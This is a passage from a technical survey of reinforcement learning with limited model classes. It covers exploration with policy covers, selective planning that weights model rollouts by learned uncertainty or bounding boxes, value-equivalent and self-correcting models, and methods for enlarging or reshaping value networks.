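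*A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats many greedy value methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods that use a value function. A smoother policy can replace the oscillation with a stable mixture of actions, but that mixture may earn only half the best return, as the oscillating example shows.

### Accurate features in only part of the environment

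Policy gradients also need a way to explore, because the agent cannot learn from rewards it never finds. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues address this with a policy cover, a collection of earlier policies that together reach many parts of the environment. Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the latest policy and record the features it encounters.
2. Give a bonus reward of 1/(1 − γ) to state–action pairs whose features the cover has rarely produced.
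3. Draw starting pairs from the cover, run the current policy from them, and fit a linear critic to the observed returns.
4. Raise the probability of actions with high estimates, repeat the third step several times, and add the best resulting policy to the cover.

Their example has a start state with two actions. Going left gives a reward of 1/2 and leads to a state where nothing more happens. Going right leads into a binary tree of depth H, with about 2^H states. The two actions at the start and the state on the left each have their own feature. The features inside the tree can be arbitrarily bad but must be orthogonal to these three.

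Suppose the best policy in the tree earns 0.3, but the bad features produce an estimate of 0.8. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning can copy the 0.8 exactly into the value of going right, because that action has its own parameter. PC-PG fits the same parameter to observed returns, which cannot average more than 0.3 once the exploration bonuses are gone, so it goes left. Backups can therefore fail here because of an ordinary overestimate, without any delusional bias.

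PC-PG provably finds a policy worth at least 1/2 − ε with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in H, the number of features and 1/ε. If the tree contains a better policy, PC-PG may miss it, because the guarantee covers only the part of the environment with good features.

Without the orthogonality, the agent could choose the worse action. Suppose that going left shared its parameter with tree actions that earn nothing, and that the cover gave both equal weight. The fitted value of going left would be 0.25, below the 0.3 available on the right, so the agent would go right. Using observed returns keeps errors inside the tree from spreading through backups, but not through shared parameters.

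The general condition is a small transfer error, ε_bias. To measure it, one takes the critic that fits best on the states and actions in the cover and computes its mean squared error on the states that a good comparison policy visits, with actions chosen at random. With A actions, PC-PG's return falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

ε + √(2A ε_bias)/(1 − γ).

In the tree example, the transfer error is zero. With two actions and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the second term is 2 if ε_bias is 0.0001 and 20 if ε_bias is 0.01. A designer cannot check this condition in advance because it depends on which states a good policy visits.

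When the class merges similar states, the guarantee depends on the average merging error over the states the comparison policy visits instead of the worst error over all states. However, Agarwal and colleagues multiply this average by 2/(1 − γ)³, while the usual worst-case bound, as they give it, multiplies the worst error by 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the new bound is tighter only if the average error is less than 1/200 of the worst error. They note that a different construction would remove one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

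### Local optima

Ranking policies by return does not ensure that a gradient method will find the best one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a pair of combination locks, each a chain of H steps. At every step, nine of ten actions lead to a dead end with no further reward, and the correct action gives a reward of −1/H. The two locks end in rewards of 5 and 2. A policy that fails immediately is a local optimum, because getting slightly further only lowers the return.

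The table compares PC-PG with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and with PPO plus an exploration bonus. It gives the share of 20 runs that succeeded.

| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the bonus, PPO often explored one lock to the end and then stopped trying the other. The policy cover prevents this kind of forgetting. The experiment tests exploration and does not show how well PC-PG works when the model class is too small.

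### When to use each approach

Direct policy search is the better choice when the simulator takes little compute, the policy class is small, and the features are known to merge states that the policy needs to tell apart. The number of episodes needed to compare policies depends on how noisy their returns are. If returns have a standard deviation of 7.1, about 800 episodes per policy are enough to detect a difference of 1 fairly reliably. Searching thousands of policies this way would take a lot of simulation, and a gradient can reduce the amount needed.

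Value-based learning is preferable when the agent must learn from logged data, when episodes are long or resource-intensive, or when the model class is rich enough that errors rarely change how the actions rank. REINFORCE needs complete returns and fresh data after each policy change.

If a simulator is fast enough for evaluation but too slow for policy-gradient training, the designer can train several agents with a value-based method and keep the one with the highest return. If each run independently has an even chance of reaching the good policy, the chance that all five of five runs miss it is about 3%. This does not help in Young and Sutton's worst-case example, where every run ends at the same bad policy. There the designer has to change what the agent learns from, either by using REINFORCE or by fitting the value of each action at A to its observed returns.

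## Making a learned environment model report its own inadequacy

A model-based agent learns an environment model as well as a value function. The environment model predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. The agent can then plan by simulating a sequence of steps, called a rollout, without taking them. Like the value function, the environment model comes from a limited class, and if that class is too small, planning can leave the agent worse off than learning from real transitions alone.

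### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. The environment may be random (aleatoric uncertainty). There may be too little data to settle the model's parameters (parameter uncertainty, which many papers call epistemic). The model class may also not contain the true dynamics, in which case even the best model in the class is inaccurate. This inaccuracy is called model inadequacy, and it remains even with unlimited training data.

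| Source | Does more data reduce it? | Does a larger class reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the environment | no | no |
| Parameter uncertainty | yes | no |
| Model inadequacy | no | yes |

The usual way to estimate how far to trust a model is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting parameters, and sometimes on different samples of the data. Where data are scarce, the networks make different predictions, and the variance between them serves as a warning. This method detects uncertainty about the parameters but can miss the inadequacy of the model class.

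The merged states from the first example pay 0 and 10, and the best single prediction for both is 5. If each network in an ensemble trains on its own samples, the variance between their predictions falls from about 0.25 at 100 samples to 0.0025 at 10,000. But the squared error stays at about 25 in both states, because all the networks converge to 5.

### Learning a variance from the model's errors

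Abbas and colleagues instead train the model to predict the size of its own errors. For an input x, the model outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimizes

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x),

where y is the observed outcome. A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best variance equals the average squared error at that input. For the merged states this gives μ = 5 and σ² = 25, so the warning persists however much data the agent collects.

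The loss was introduced in 1994 to estimate noise that varies with the input. It also works for detecting inadequacy because the learned variance increases with errors that come from the model being too small, just as it does with noise. The variance therefore can't distinguish inadequacy from noise. This matters little for an agent whose model predicts only one next state, since the prediction is unreliable in both cases.

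Abbas and colleagues first tested the idea on a regression problem. They drew 5,000 points from y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with x between −1 and 2, and trained networks of three sizes:

| Network | Hidden layers | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 | 64 |
| Medium | 1 | 2,048 |
| Small | 1 | 64 |

They compared the learned variance with four estimates of parameter uncertainty, including an ensemble of ten networks and dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the prediction changes. The large network fitted the curve, and the parameter-uncertainty methods correctly gave high variance outside the training range. The medium and small networks fitted parts of the curve badly, and within the training range only the learned variance reliably showed which parts. The network that predicted the variance had only 64 hidden units in every case, so locating a model's errors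 can take less capacity than correcting them.

A one-layer network with 64 rectified linear units can represent 64 straight segments, enough to follow this curve to within about 0.05 everywhere. The small network in this test therefore fit poorly largely because training did not find the best parameters, rather than because the model class was too small. The learned variance still revealed the errors, which is useful in practice, but a high variance does not prove that the designer needs a larger network.

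### Selective planning step by step

Selective planning means using the model only where its predictions are reliable. Abbas and colleagues built it into model-based value expansion (MVE), which adds simulated steps to DQN's targets. An h-step target is the sum of the discounted rewards over h steps plus the discounted value estimate of the state reached. Ordinary MVE averages the targets for different h equally. The selective version works as follows:

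1. From a stored state and action, simulate a rollout of up to H steps, choosing the greedy action at each new state.
2. Compute the target U_h for every length h from 1 to H.
3. Add the learned variances of all state variables over the first h steps to get a cumulative variance v_h.
4. Give U_h a weight proportional to e^{−v_h/τ}, where the temperature τ sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
5. Move the Q-value toward the weighted average of the targets.

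With τ = 0.1 and cumulative variances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the four targets get weights of about 54%, 33%, 12% and 1%. Long rollouts therefore get much weight only where the model predicts well.

The main experiment used Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height. Each environment model had one hidden layer of 4, 16, 64 or 128 units, and each learning curve averaged 30 runs. Unselective MVE could speed up learning with the larger models but severely harmed it with the two smallest. With selective planning, even the agent with the four-unit model reached DQN's final performance with less experience than DQN needed. The agent gave long rollouts less weight when the model was smaller, as intended.

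Two further tests support the explanation. Training the model with the new loss but weighting all targets equally did not prevent the failure, so the benefit came from the weighting. Replacing the learned variance with the variance of a five-network ensemble worked about as well early in training, but performance later collapsed, as one would expect if the networks converged to similar wrong predictions.

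Abbas and colleagues combined the two signals by training 20 four-unit networks, each with its own learned variance, and adding the average of these variances to the variance between the networks' means. Throughout training, the sum correlated more strongly with the true squared error than either part did. As the agent learned, the variance between the means became less informative on its own, while the learned variance became more informative.

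### The Go-Right problem

The variance of a model's predicted state can be a poor guide to the model's inadequacy, because it may be high without affecting the agent's values or low despite an error that does affect them. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed the Go-Right problem to show both failures.

An agent starts at the left end of a hallway, ten steps from a prize location. Moving right gives a reward of −1 and moving left gives 0. A status light switches between three intensities in a fixed pattern that depends on its last two values. If the light is at full intensity when the agent enters the prize location, the agent wins, and moving right then gives a reward of 3 per step for as long as the agent stays there. Two prize lights turn on together to show the win.

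This environment is deterministic, but the environment model uses only the current observation, so it cannot predict the status light. The light is at full intensity a third of the time. A model that predicts averages therefore gives each prize light an intensity of 1/3, which never occurs. The agent's value table treats anything below 1/2 as off, so planning never finds the prize. Even one simulated step stopped the agent from learning to go right.

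A model that samples each light separately also fails. It turns each light on with probability 1/3, so the win has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. At γ = 0.9 a win is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Suppose the agent can step back and try again after each failure, and each attempt succeeds independently. With a 1/3 chance per attempt, the attempts are worth about 6.7 from the start of the hallway, slightly more than the 6.1 the agent loses by walking to the last position before the prize. With the model's 1/9 chance they are worth only 2.8, so the walk looks like a mistake.

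Talvitie and colleagues then increased the number of prize lights to ten without changing the task. The model's probability of a win fell to (1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049. If we count a win as 30 and every other outcome as 0, the variance that the model predicts almost vanishes:

| | Two lights | Ten lights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of entries that win | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of a win under the model | 1/9 | 1/59,049 |
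| Predicted variance of the value | 89 | 0.015 |
| Difference between best and worst value | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that 40 sampled rollouts include a win | 99% | 0.07% |

The model is no better with ten lights than with two, so a small predicted variance does not prove that its predictions are safe to use. The variance depends on how the model represents the state and on how often each outcome appears in the training data.

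In the two-light version, the measure used by Abbas and colleagues has the opposite fault. It adds up the variance of every state variable, and the status light's intensity always has a high variance, although it has little effect on the values in most positions. The agent therefore hardly used its model and performed about as well as Q-learning. It still did much better than unselective planning, which failed.

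Measuring the variance of the multi-step targets excludes variation that doesn't affect them. Talvitie and colleagues found that, with 40 sampled rollouts per update, this let the agent use the two-light model well, but with ten lights the agent did worse than Q-learning. Replacing the variance with the difference between the highest and lowest sampled targets helped, but the agent still did worse than Q-learning because 40 rollouts almost never include a win.

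### Bounding-box inference

Bounding-box inference computes the range of possible targets without sampling. It replaces each simulated state with a box that holds a lowest and a highest value for every state variable. The procedure is:

1. Start at the real next state, a box of zero width.
2. Find the lowest and highest Q-value of each action anywhere in the box. Keep every action whose highest value is at least as large as the best of the lowest values, since it could be the greedy one.
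3. Compute the lowest and highest outcome of each state variable and of the reward, over all states in the box and all remaining actions. These form the next box.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to the desired length.
5. Compute the target twice, once from the highest rewards and final values and once from the lowest. The difference replaces v_h in the weights for selective planning.

For example, if three actions have value ranges of 2 to 6, 5 to 9 and 1 to 4, the highest lower bound is 5. The third action drops out because its range ends below 5, and the first two remain.

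In Go-Right, every prize light can be on or off when the agent enters the prize location, so the box includes the winning state whether there are two lights or ten, regardless of how probable the win is. The agent still computes the targets from the ordinary average prediction and uses the boxes only to weight them.

Talvitie and colleagues tested this with hand-coded models and with regression trees and neural networks that learned during training. They averaged the results over 50 runs of each method. The results below are for the ten-light version.

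| Model | Variance or range of 40 sampled targets | Bounding boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | worse than Q-learning | about as good as with two lights |
| Regression tree | severe failure | better than Q-learning |
| Neural network | good performance | better than Q-learning, by less than with the other models |

Sampling did well with neural networks partly by luck. The networks mostly failed to learn that the prize lights could turn on. Their rollouts instead reached both common states with high values and almost unseen states with values near zero, which made the variance large. With two lights and regression trees, sampled variance did slightly better than bounding boxes, so ranges are not always a better measure than variance.

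An agent could also succeed in Go-Right by overestimating the prize. Lowering γ to 0.85 tests for this, because the discounted penalties for reaching the prize then total about 5.4, while the discounted prize is worth at most 3.9. Every selective method correctly learned to stay left in this setting.

The evidence from Acrobot is less clear. Talvitie and colleagues limited the trees to 100 leaves and the networks to eight hidden units, and added a second version of the task with an irrelevant random variable. Bounding boxes avoided planning failure in all four experiments, but did no better than Q-learning in the ordinary version. In that version with trees, the simple one-step variance beat every other method, which the researchers could not explain. With networks and the irrelevant variable, all the selective methods learned faster than Q-learning, and the methods based on ranges did best.

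The main drawback of bounding boxes is that they can be far too wide. They treat the variables as independent, so if two variables always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference gets a range of −1 to 1 although it is always 0. In a neural network, each layer passes such loose ranges on to the next, which widens them further. The agent then makes less use of a model that could have helped.

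The method also needs a model that can process ranges. A tree can store the lowest and highest outcomes in each leaf, while the networks learned the 5th and 95th percentiles to approximate the extremes. The box can miss rare outcomes that are absent from the data or beyond those percentiles. In a truly random environment, even a perfect model produces wide ranges, which would make the agent plan with it less.

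### Choosing a model by the return it produces

Selective planning takes the model as given and limits the harm from using it. A designer can instead change how the agent chooses a model from the class. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable. If the class is too small, the maximum-likelihood model may not be the most useful one.

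*Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) splits the lost return into two parts. Representational bias is the return lost because even the best model in the class leads to an imperfect policy. Learning bias is the further return lost because the algorithm picks a different model. These correspond to the approximation error and the error added by the algorithm, but are measured in return.

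Reward Based Model Search treats the model's parameters as an indirect description of a policy. It plans a policy for each candidate model and estimates that policy's return by building artificial episodes from logged data. At each step of an episode, it takes the logged transition closest to the current state and chosen action, then continues from that transition's outcome. The search starts from both the maximum-likelihood model and random points. It adjusts one parameter at a time and keeps changes that raise the estimated return.

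| Task and source of misspecification | Maximum likelihood | Chosen by return | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car with an unmodelled rock, total reward | −500 | −116 | −107 |
| Pole balancing with unmodelled wind, total reward | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| Real pole in flowing water, seconds upright out of 10 | 0.8 | 10 | unknown |

In the first task, a score of −500 means that the car never reached the goal. The data also included a second valley with different dynamics, but the maximum-likelihood model still failed when those data were removed. The water experiment is the most convincing because no one had built the misspecification into a simulator. Joseph and colleagues used about 45 minutes of data from poor controllers and a standard three-parameter model that ignores the fluid. The resulting controller kept the pole up for the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

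With unlimited computation and infinitely dense data, the method finds the best model in the class. With less data, the artificial episodes can jump between distant states, making the return estimates inaccurate. The method also has to plan a new policy for every candidate model, which is practical when the model has three parameters but hardly practical when it is a large neural network.

### Value-equivalent models

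Value equivalence is a less direct way to fit a model for its use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if both give the same backups:

T^π v = T̃^π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T̃^π is the Bellman operator computed with the model. Training minimizes the total difference between the two sides.

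Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their values are 0, 0 and 10. The expected value is 3. The model class can only express distributions that give B and C the same probability p. Maximum likelihood gives p = 0.2, for an expected value of 2. A value-equivalent model uses p = 0.3, which gives the correct expected value.

| | A | B | C | Expected value | Expected value if B were also worth 10 |
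|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |

A model fitted to one set of value functions can be badly wrong for another, and the agent's value function changes as it learns. Adding more functions to V and more policies to Π reduces this risk, but fewer models are then equivalent to the environment. If the sets include all functions and all policies, only a perfect model is equivalent, and a limited model class may not contain one.

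An agent with a linear value function needs less from its model because its values are weighted sums of features. If the model gives the right backup for each feature, it gives the right backup for every function the agent can represent, so for this agent it is as good as the true environment. The value function's structural bias remains, since the agent would have it even with perfect predictions.

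Grimm and colleagues compared models fitted by value equivalence and by maximum likelihood on two small grid tasks and on pole balancing, while varying the models' capacity. Value equivalence led to better policies, by the widest margin when the model was most restricted. The model class was not guaranteed to contain an equivalent model in any of these experiments. The researchers also interpret MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games using a learned model, as an application of the principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) motivates such methods by arguing that conventional training does not account for how the agent will use the model and may use capacity on irrelevant details.

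Talvitie and colleagues object that these methods redefine accuracy but still rely on the model being accurate. A value-equivalence loss that stays above zero does not identify which predictions the agent should avoid, so selective planning could still be useful.

### Models that recover from their own errors

A small error in one predicted state can produce much larger errors later in a rollout, because the model has never trained on states like the one it just generated. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates this with a simple shooting game. Each target has a small bullseye that moves back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so it cannot predict which way the bullseye will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly. But one misplaced bullseye makes the predicted image unlike any real one, so the next prediction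 is worse, and whole targets vanish within a few steps.

The remedy is to run the model and the environment side by side with the same actions. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict the real next state from the real current state. Self-correcting training replaces the real current state with the one the model generated, so the model learns to return to a plausible image after a mistake.

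Talvitie proved that the resulting training error bounds the error in planned values more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. The proof requires a deterministic environment and simulated actions that do not depend on the state. In a random environment, training would penalize even a perfect model when, for example, a coin landed heads in the environment and tails in the model.

The self-correcting method learned a good policy when the bullseyes moved and ordinary training did not, but ordinary training did better when the bullseyes were fixed and the model class contained a perfect model. The method also used a separate model for each step of the rollout. A single shared model got worse as training rollouts grew longer, even though its class contained a perfect model, because it learned new errors from trying to correct badly distorted images.

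The reward function needs the same treatment. In Go-Right, the average model produces prize lights at 1/3 intensity, and no real transition shows what reward should follow. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) found that even a perfect reward function can make planning fail severely when the states come from a flawed model. Training the reward function on the model's states significantly improved performance.

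### Recent limits on rollouts

Most methods published since 2025 end a rollout where the model becomes unreliable, instead of giving the rollout less weight. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduces Infoprop, which uses an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. It treats the variances as randomness in the environment and the disagreement between the means as model error. It ends a rollout when the estimated loss of information from this disagreement is too large, either in a single step or in total over the rollout so far.

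*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-wheeled robot that used Infoprop to learn to race from 11 minutes of real experience and clearly beat a conventional model-based controller. A related method for safe exploration reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit their expected number.

Long rollouts can also reduce errors in the value function. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) trains agents on fixed datasets and stops rollouts according to ensemble disagreement, typically after 64 to 512 steps. An H-step target multiplies the final value estimate by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512, so an overestimated final value affects the target less as the rollout gets longer. Versions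 with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, the full method performed about as well as the leading methods that penalize unfamiliar actions, and it beat the previous best results on seven.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar threshold while training the environment model itself, mainly to save computation.

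All these methods measure parameter uncertainty, and none of their stopping rules is designed to detect inadequacy. The 2025 Infoprop paper explicitly assumes that model bias is negligible wherever the agent uses the model, and the 2026 paper assumes sufficient model capacity. For the merged states, every member of the ensemble would eventually predict a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. Their disagreement would vanish, so Infoprop would treat the variance as noise in the environment and continue the rollout. It would generate values spread around 5, although the only real values are 0 and 10.

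The assumption may be reasonable for large networks that observe the full state of a robot, and the racing result suggests that it held well enough there. It is riskier when the model is small or the observations are incomplete. Uncertainty estimates can be poor even when the model is adequate, and the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites work in which they were unreliable enough to impair performance.

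A designer can test the assumption by tracking ensemble disagreement and prediction error on held-out transitions as the data grow. If the disagreement approaches zero while the error levels off above zero, the remaining error comes from noise, an inadequate model or a failure of training. In a deterministic simulator, it can't come from noise. In a stochastic simulator, the designer can measure the noise by repeating the same action from the same full simulator state many times, then compare it with the remaining error.

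## Enlarging or reshaping the model class

When an error comes from the model class, a larger network may reduce it. If the new class contains the old one, the approximation error cannot rise, but the error that the algorithm adds can, and training may leave the extra capacity unused. A larger network also cannot separate states whose inputs are identical. If the two merged states from the first example produce the same sensor readings, the agent needs another sensor to tell them apart.

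### Nominal and effective capacity

A network's architecture and number of parameters determine its nominal capacity, but its effective capacity after training can be much lower. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in the last hidden layer, whose outputs are the features for a final linear layer. Let Φ be the matrix with one row per state–action pair and one column per feature. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d measure how strongly the features vary along d independent directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total:

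srank(Φ) = min{k : (σ₁ + … + σ_k)/(σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99}

Suppose a layer with four features has singular values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 early in training. The first three make up only 86% of the total, so the effective rank is 4. If the values later become 100, 4, 0.5 and 0.3, the first two make up 99.2% and the effective rank is 2. The two weak directions still exist, but the final layer would need very large weights to use them. Most states now have nearly parallel feature vectors, so training has produced a mild form of aliasing.

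When Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed Atari datasets, the effective rank of the learned features often fell to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512, and scores generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent this drop. For agents that collected their own data, more updates per environment step made the rank fall sooner. On small grid mazes from Justin Fu's 2019 study, the features also became worse at fitting Q∗ as their rank fell. A method that retrains only the last layer, such as ConQUR, cannot recover features lost in this way.

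The rank also fell when they evaluated a fixed policy, so the max is not the cause. Restarting the network from random parameters before each round of fitting did not help. But the rank did not collapse when they fitted observed returns or Q∗ directly. They conclude that the collapse comes from combining bootstrapping with gradient descent.

Part of the theory treats the network as a regularized regression for a fixed policy. After k rounds, the rewards have been multiplied by the sum I + S + … + S^(k−1), where S combines the discounted transitions with the shrinkage caused by regularization. If S scales a direction by s, the sum scales it by (1 − s^k)/(1 − s).

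| Rounds | s = 0.9 | s = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |

The strong direction increasingly dominates, which can lower the effective rank. But exact backups without regularization produce a sum of the same form and converge to the true values, so a growing ratio is not in itself an error.

Kumar and colleagues then penalized the difference σ₁² − σ_d² to keep the directions balanced. On fixed Atari datasets, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for fixed datasets, in 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. With online data, it raised the median performance of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 20.6%, but lowered that of plain DQN by 11.5%. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause.

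### Training values by classification

Value networks normally learn by minimizing a squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced this regression with classification. Their network assigns a probability p̂_i to each of a fixed set of values z_i, and the Q-value is the average Σ p̂_i z_i. Their best method, HL-Gauss, turns each target into probabilities by centring a normal curve on it and giving each bin the area under its part of the curve. For a target of 4.6, bins one unit wide and a standard deviation of 0.75, the result is:

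| Centre of bin | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3% | 6.9% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The average is still 4.6. Training minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ p_i log p̂_i between these probabilities p_i and the network's own.

Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss made large networks more useful. On 63 variants of the Atari game Asteroids, agents trained with squared error got much worse as the network grew to 44 million parameters, while those trained with HL-Gauss improved slightly. With a single 80-million-parameter network for 40 games, HL-Gauss scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result. On a simulated robot that grasps kitchen objects, its peak performance was 67% higher than that of squared error with the same 60-million-parameter architecture.

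Greater expressivity does not explain these gains. The new output cannot represent values outside the range of the bins, and training the same output with a squared error did not help. Most of the advantage disappeared when the agent learned the values of a fixed policy with SARSA, so part of the benefit comes from handling moving targets better.

HL-Gauss also handled noise better than squared error. Its advantage largely vanished on Atari when actions were not randomly repeated. The paper's text and main results agree on this, although a caption contradicts it. A new linear layer trained on the features HL-Gauss had learned also produced a better policy, so classification seems to preserve effective capacity.

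### What scaling laws measure

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, asked how much data an agent needs to reach a chosen return. They used 12 simulated control tasks, held the network size fixed and varied u, the number of updates per collected transition. The 2025 work by Preston Fu and colleagues added the network size N:

data needed ≈ D_min + (a/u)^α + (b/N)^β

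The constants depend on the task and the chosen return. More updates and a larger network each reduce the data needed, but neither brings it below D_min. The formula was off by 10% on average for the settings used to fit it and by 18% outside their range. Increasing only the number of updates required 26% more data than the best combination of the two, and enlarging only the network required 11% more.

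The best batch size also depended on network size, differing about 40-fold between networks at eight updates per transition. Using a batch 8 to 16 times too small raised the data needed by 52%, and using one 8 to 16 times too large raised it by 30%. A designer who enlarges a network but keeps the old batch size may therefore underestimate the benefit of the larger network.

Wider networks probably help partly because they are more expressive, since they produced better targets in the earlier experiment with passive networks. But these laws only predict how soon an agent reaches a return that some runs did reach, so they cannot be used to detect structural bias that keeps every run from reaching a higher one.

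The networks in these width studies already included regularization. Without it, widening or deepening a value network often lowers performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to overfitting, unstable optimization and loss of plasticity (a reduced ability to fit new targets). It also cites work in which removing random connections before training helped large networks, even though this makes the model class smaller.

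*TQL* (2026) finds a more specific cause in transformers, the architecture used in language models. Attention, the mechanism transformers use to weight each part of the input, collapses in larger value networks. Preventing the collapse allowed larger networks to perform better. This gain comes from optimization, because training had failed to use capacity the networks already had.

### Flow-matching critics

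Another way to add capacity is to apply the same network several times. *floq* (Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a random number z and moves it step by step to a Q-value. At each step, the network receives the state, the action, the current number and the time t between 0 and 1, and predicts a velocity. Each of the K steps adds 1/K of the predicted velocity to the current number.

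Training works as follows:

1. Compute the target y from the reward and the average value that a delayed copy of the critic gives the next state and action.
2. Draw a starting number z and a random time t.
3. Compute the point x = (1 − t)z + ty on the straight line from z to y.
4. Train the network to predict the velocity y − z at that point.

If z = 2, y = 10 and K = 4, the ideal path is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Suppose the first step goes to 5 by mistake. Since y − z = (y − x)/(1 − t), a network that fits its training data exactly then predicts (10 − 5)/0.75 = 6.67, and the next three steps lead to 6.67, 8.33 and 10. The later steps correct the early mistake, but they cannot correct an error in the target y.

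On 50 simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, floq raised the average success rate from 47% to 56% using the same settings for every task. In the five hardest environments, the rate rose from 21% to 34%, or to 38% with settings tuned to each environment. Averaging eight ordinary critics took the same computation as eight floq steps but performed worse. The best residual networks of up to 32 layers, in which each block adds a correction to the previous result, also performed worse.

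A further experiment trained the velocity only at t = 0 and used a single step, which removes the repeated computation.

| Environment | Ordinary critic | One step, trained at t = 0 | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, medium | 58% | 94% | 98% |
| Humanoid maze, large | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Ant maze, giant | 11% | 39% | 86% |
| Two cubes | 36% | 38% | 72% |

In the humanoid mazes, most of the gain came without repeated computation. The paper suggests that predicting the distance to the target from many random starting points teaches the network better features. In the other two environments the repeated steps mattered more, but adding steps did not always help. In the giant ant maze, 8 and 16 steps did worse than 4.

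Other researchers had suggested that flow critics work because they learn the whole distribution of returns. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) compared a flow critic trained to learn this distribution with one trained only on expected values. The distributional version had a lower success rate in two of four environments (30% against 52%, and 74% against 86%) and the same rate in the other two.

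They attribute the gains to the correction of early errors and to better plasticity, since the later steps can absorb part of a change in the targets without large changes to the features. Critics with the same computation graph but no training signal at the intermediate steps performed worse, so at least part of the gain comes from optimization rather than expressivity.

### Shortening the chain of backups

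Park and colleagues found that on long tasks, shortening the chain of backups can help more than enlarging the network. One way to shorten it is to include more real rewards in each target before bootstrapping. This leaves the model class unchanged, so the gain cannot come from expressivity.

Park and colleagues also proposed SHARSA, in which a high-level policy suggests several subgoals that resemble states reached in the data, and a value function picks the best one. A low-level policy then imitates the logged actions that led to such subgoals. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four of their hardest tasks, though neither mastered them all.

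Multi-step targets can introduce their own structural bias. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 6 or move to a second state, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. Both actions appear equally often in the dataset. At γ = 0.9, a one-step backup with a max gives the move a value of 9. A two-step target uses the logged second reward and averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent takes the safe reward, even with more data or a larger network.

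*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the logged behaviour is nearly optimal over short segments. Shortening the horizon is therefore safest when the data contain competent behaviour and errors in long chains of backups are the larger problem.

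### QMIX, a class restricted on purpose

Designers sometimes restrict the model class to make the maximum over actions easier to compute. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. *ConcaveQ* (2023) describes two standard methods that avoid comparing them all. Both give each agent i its own value Q_i. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add these values to get the team's value Q_tot. QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one of the Q_i rises. With either method, each agent can maximize its own Q_i, and the resulting joint action maximizes Q_tot.

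The restriction rules out tasks in which the better action for one agent depends on what the other does. Suppose that two robots can each lift a beam or wait:
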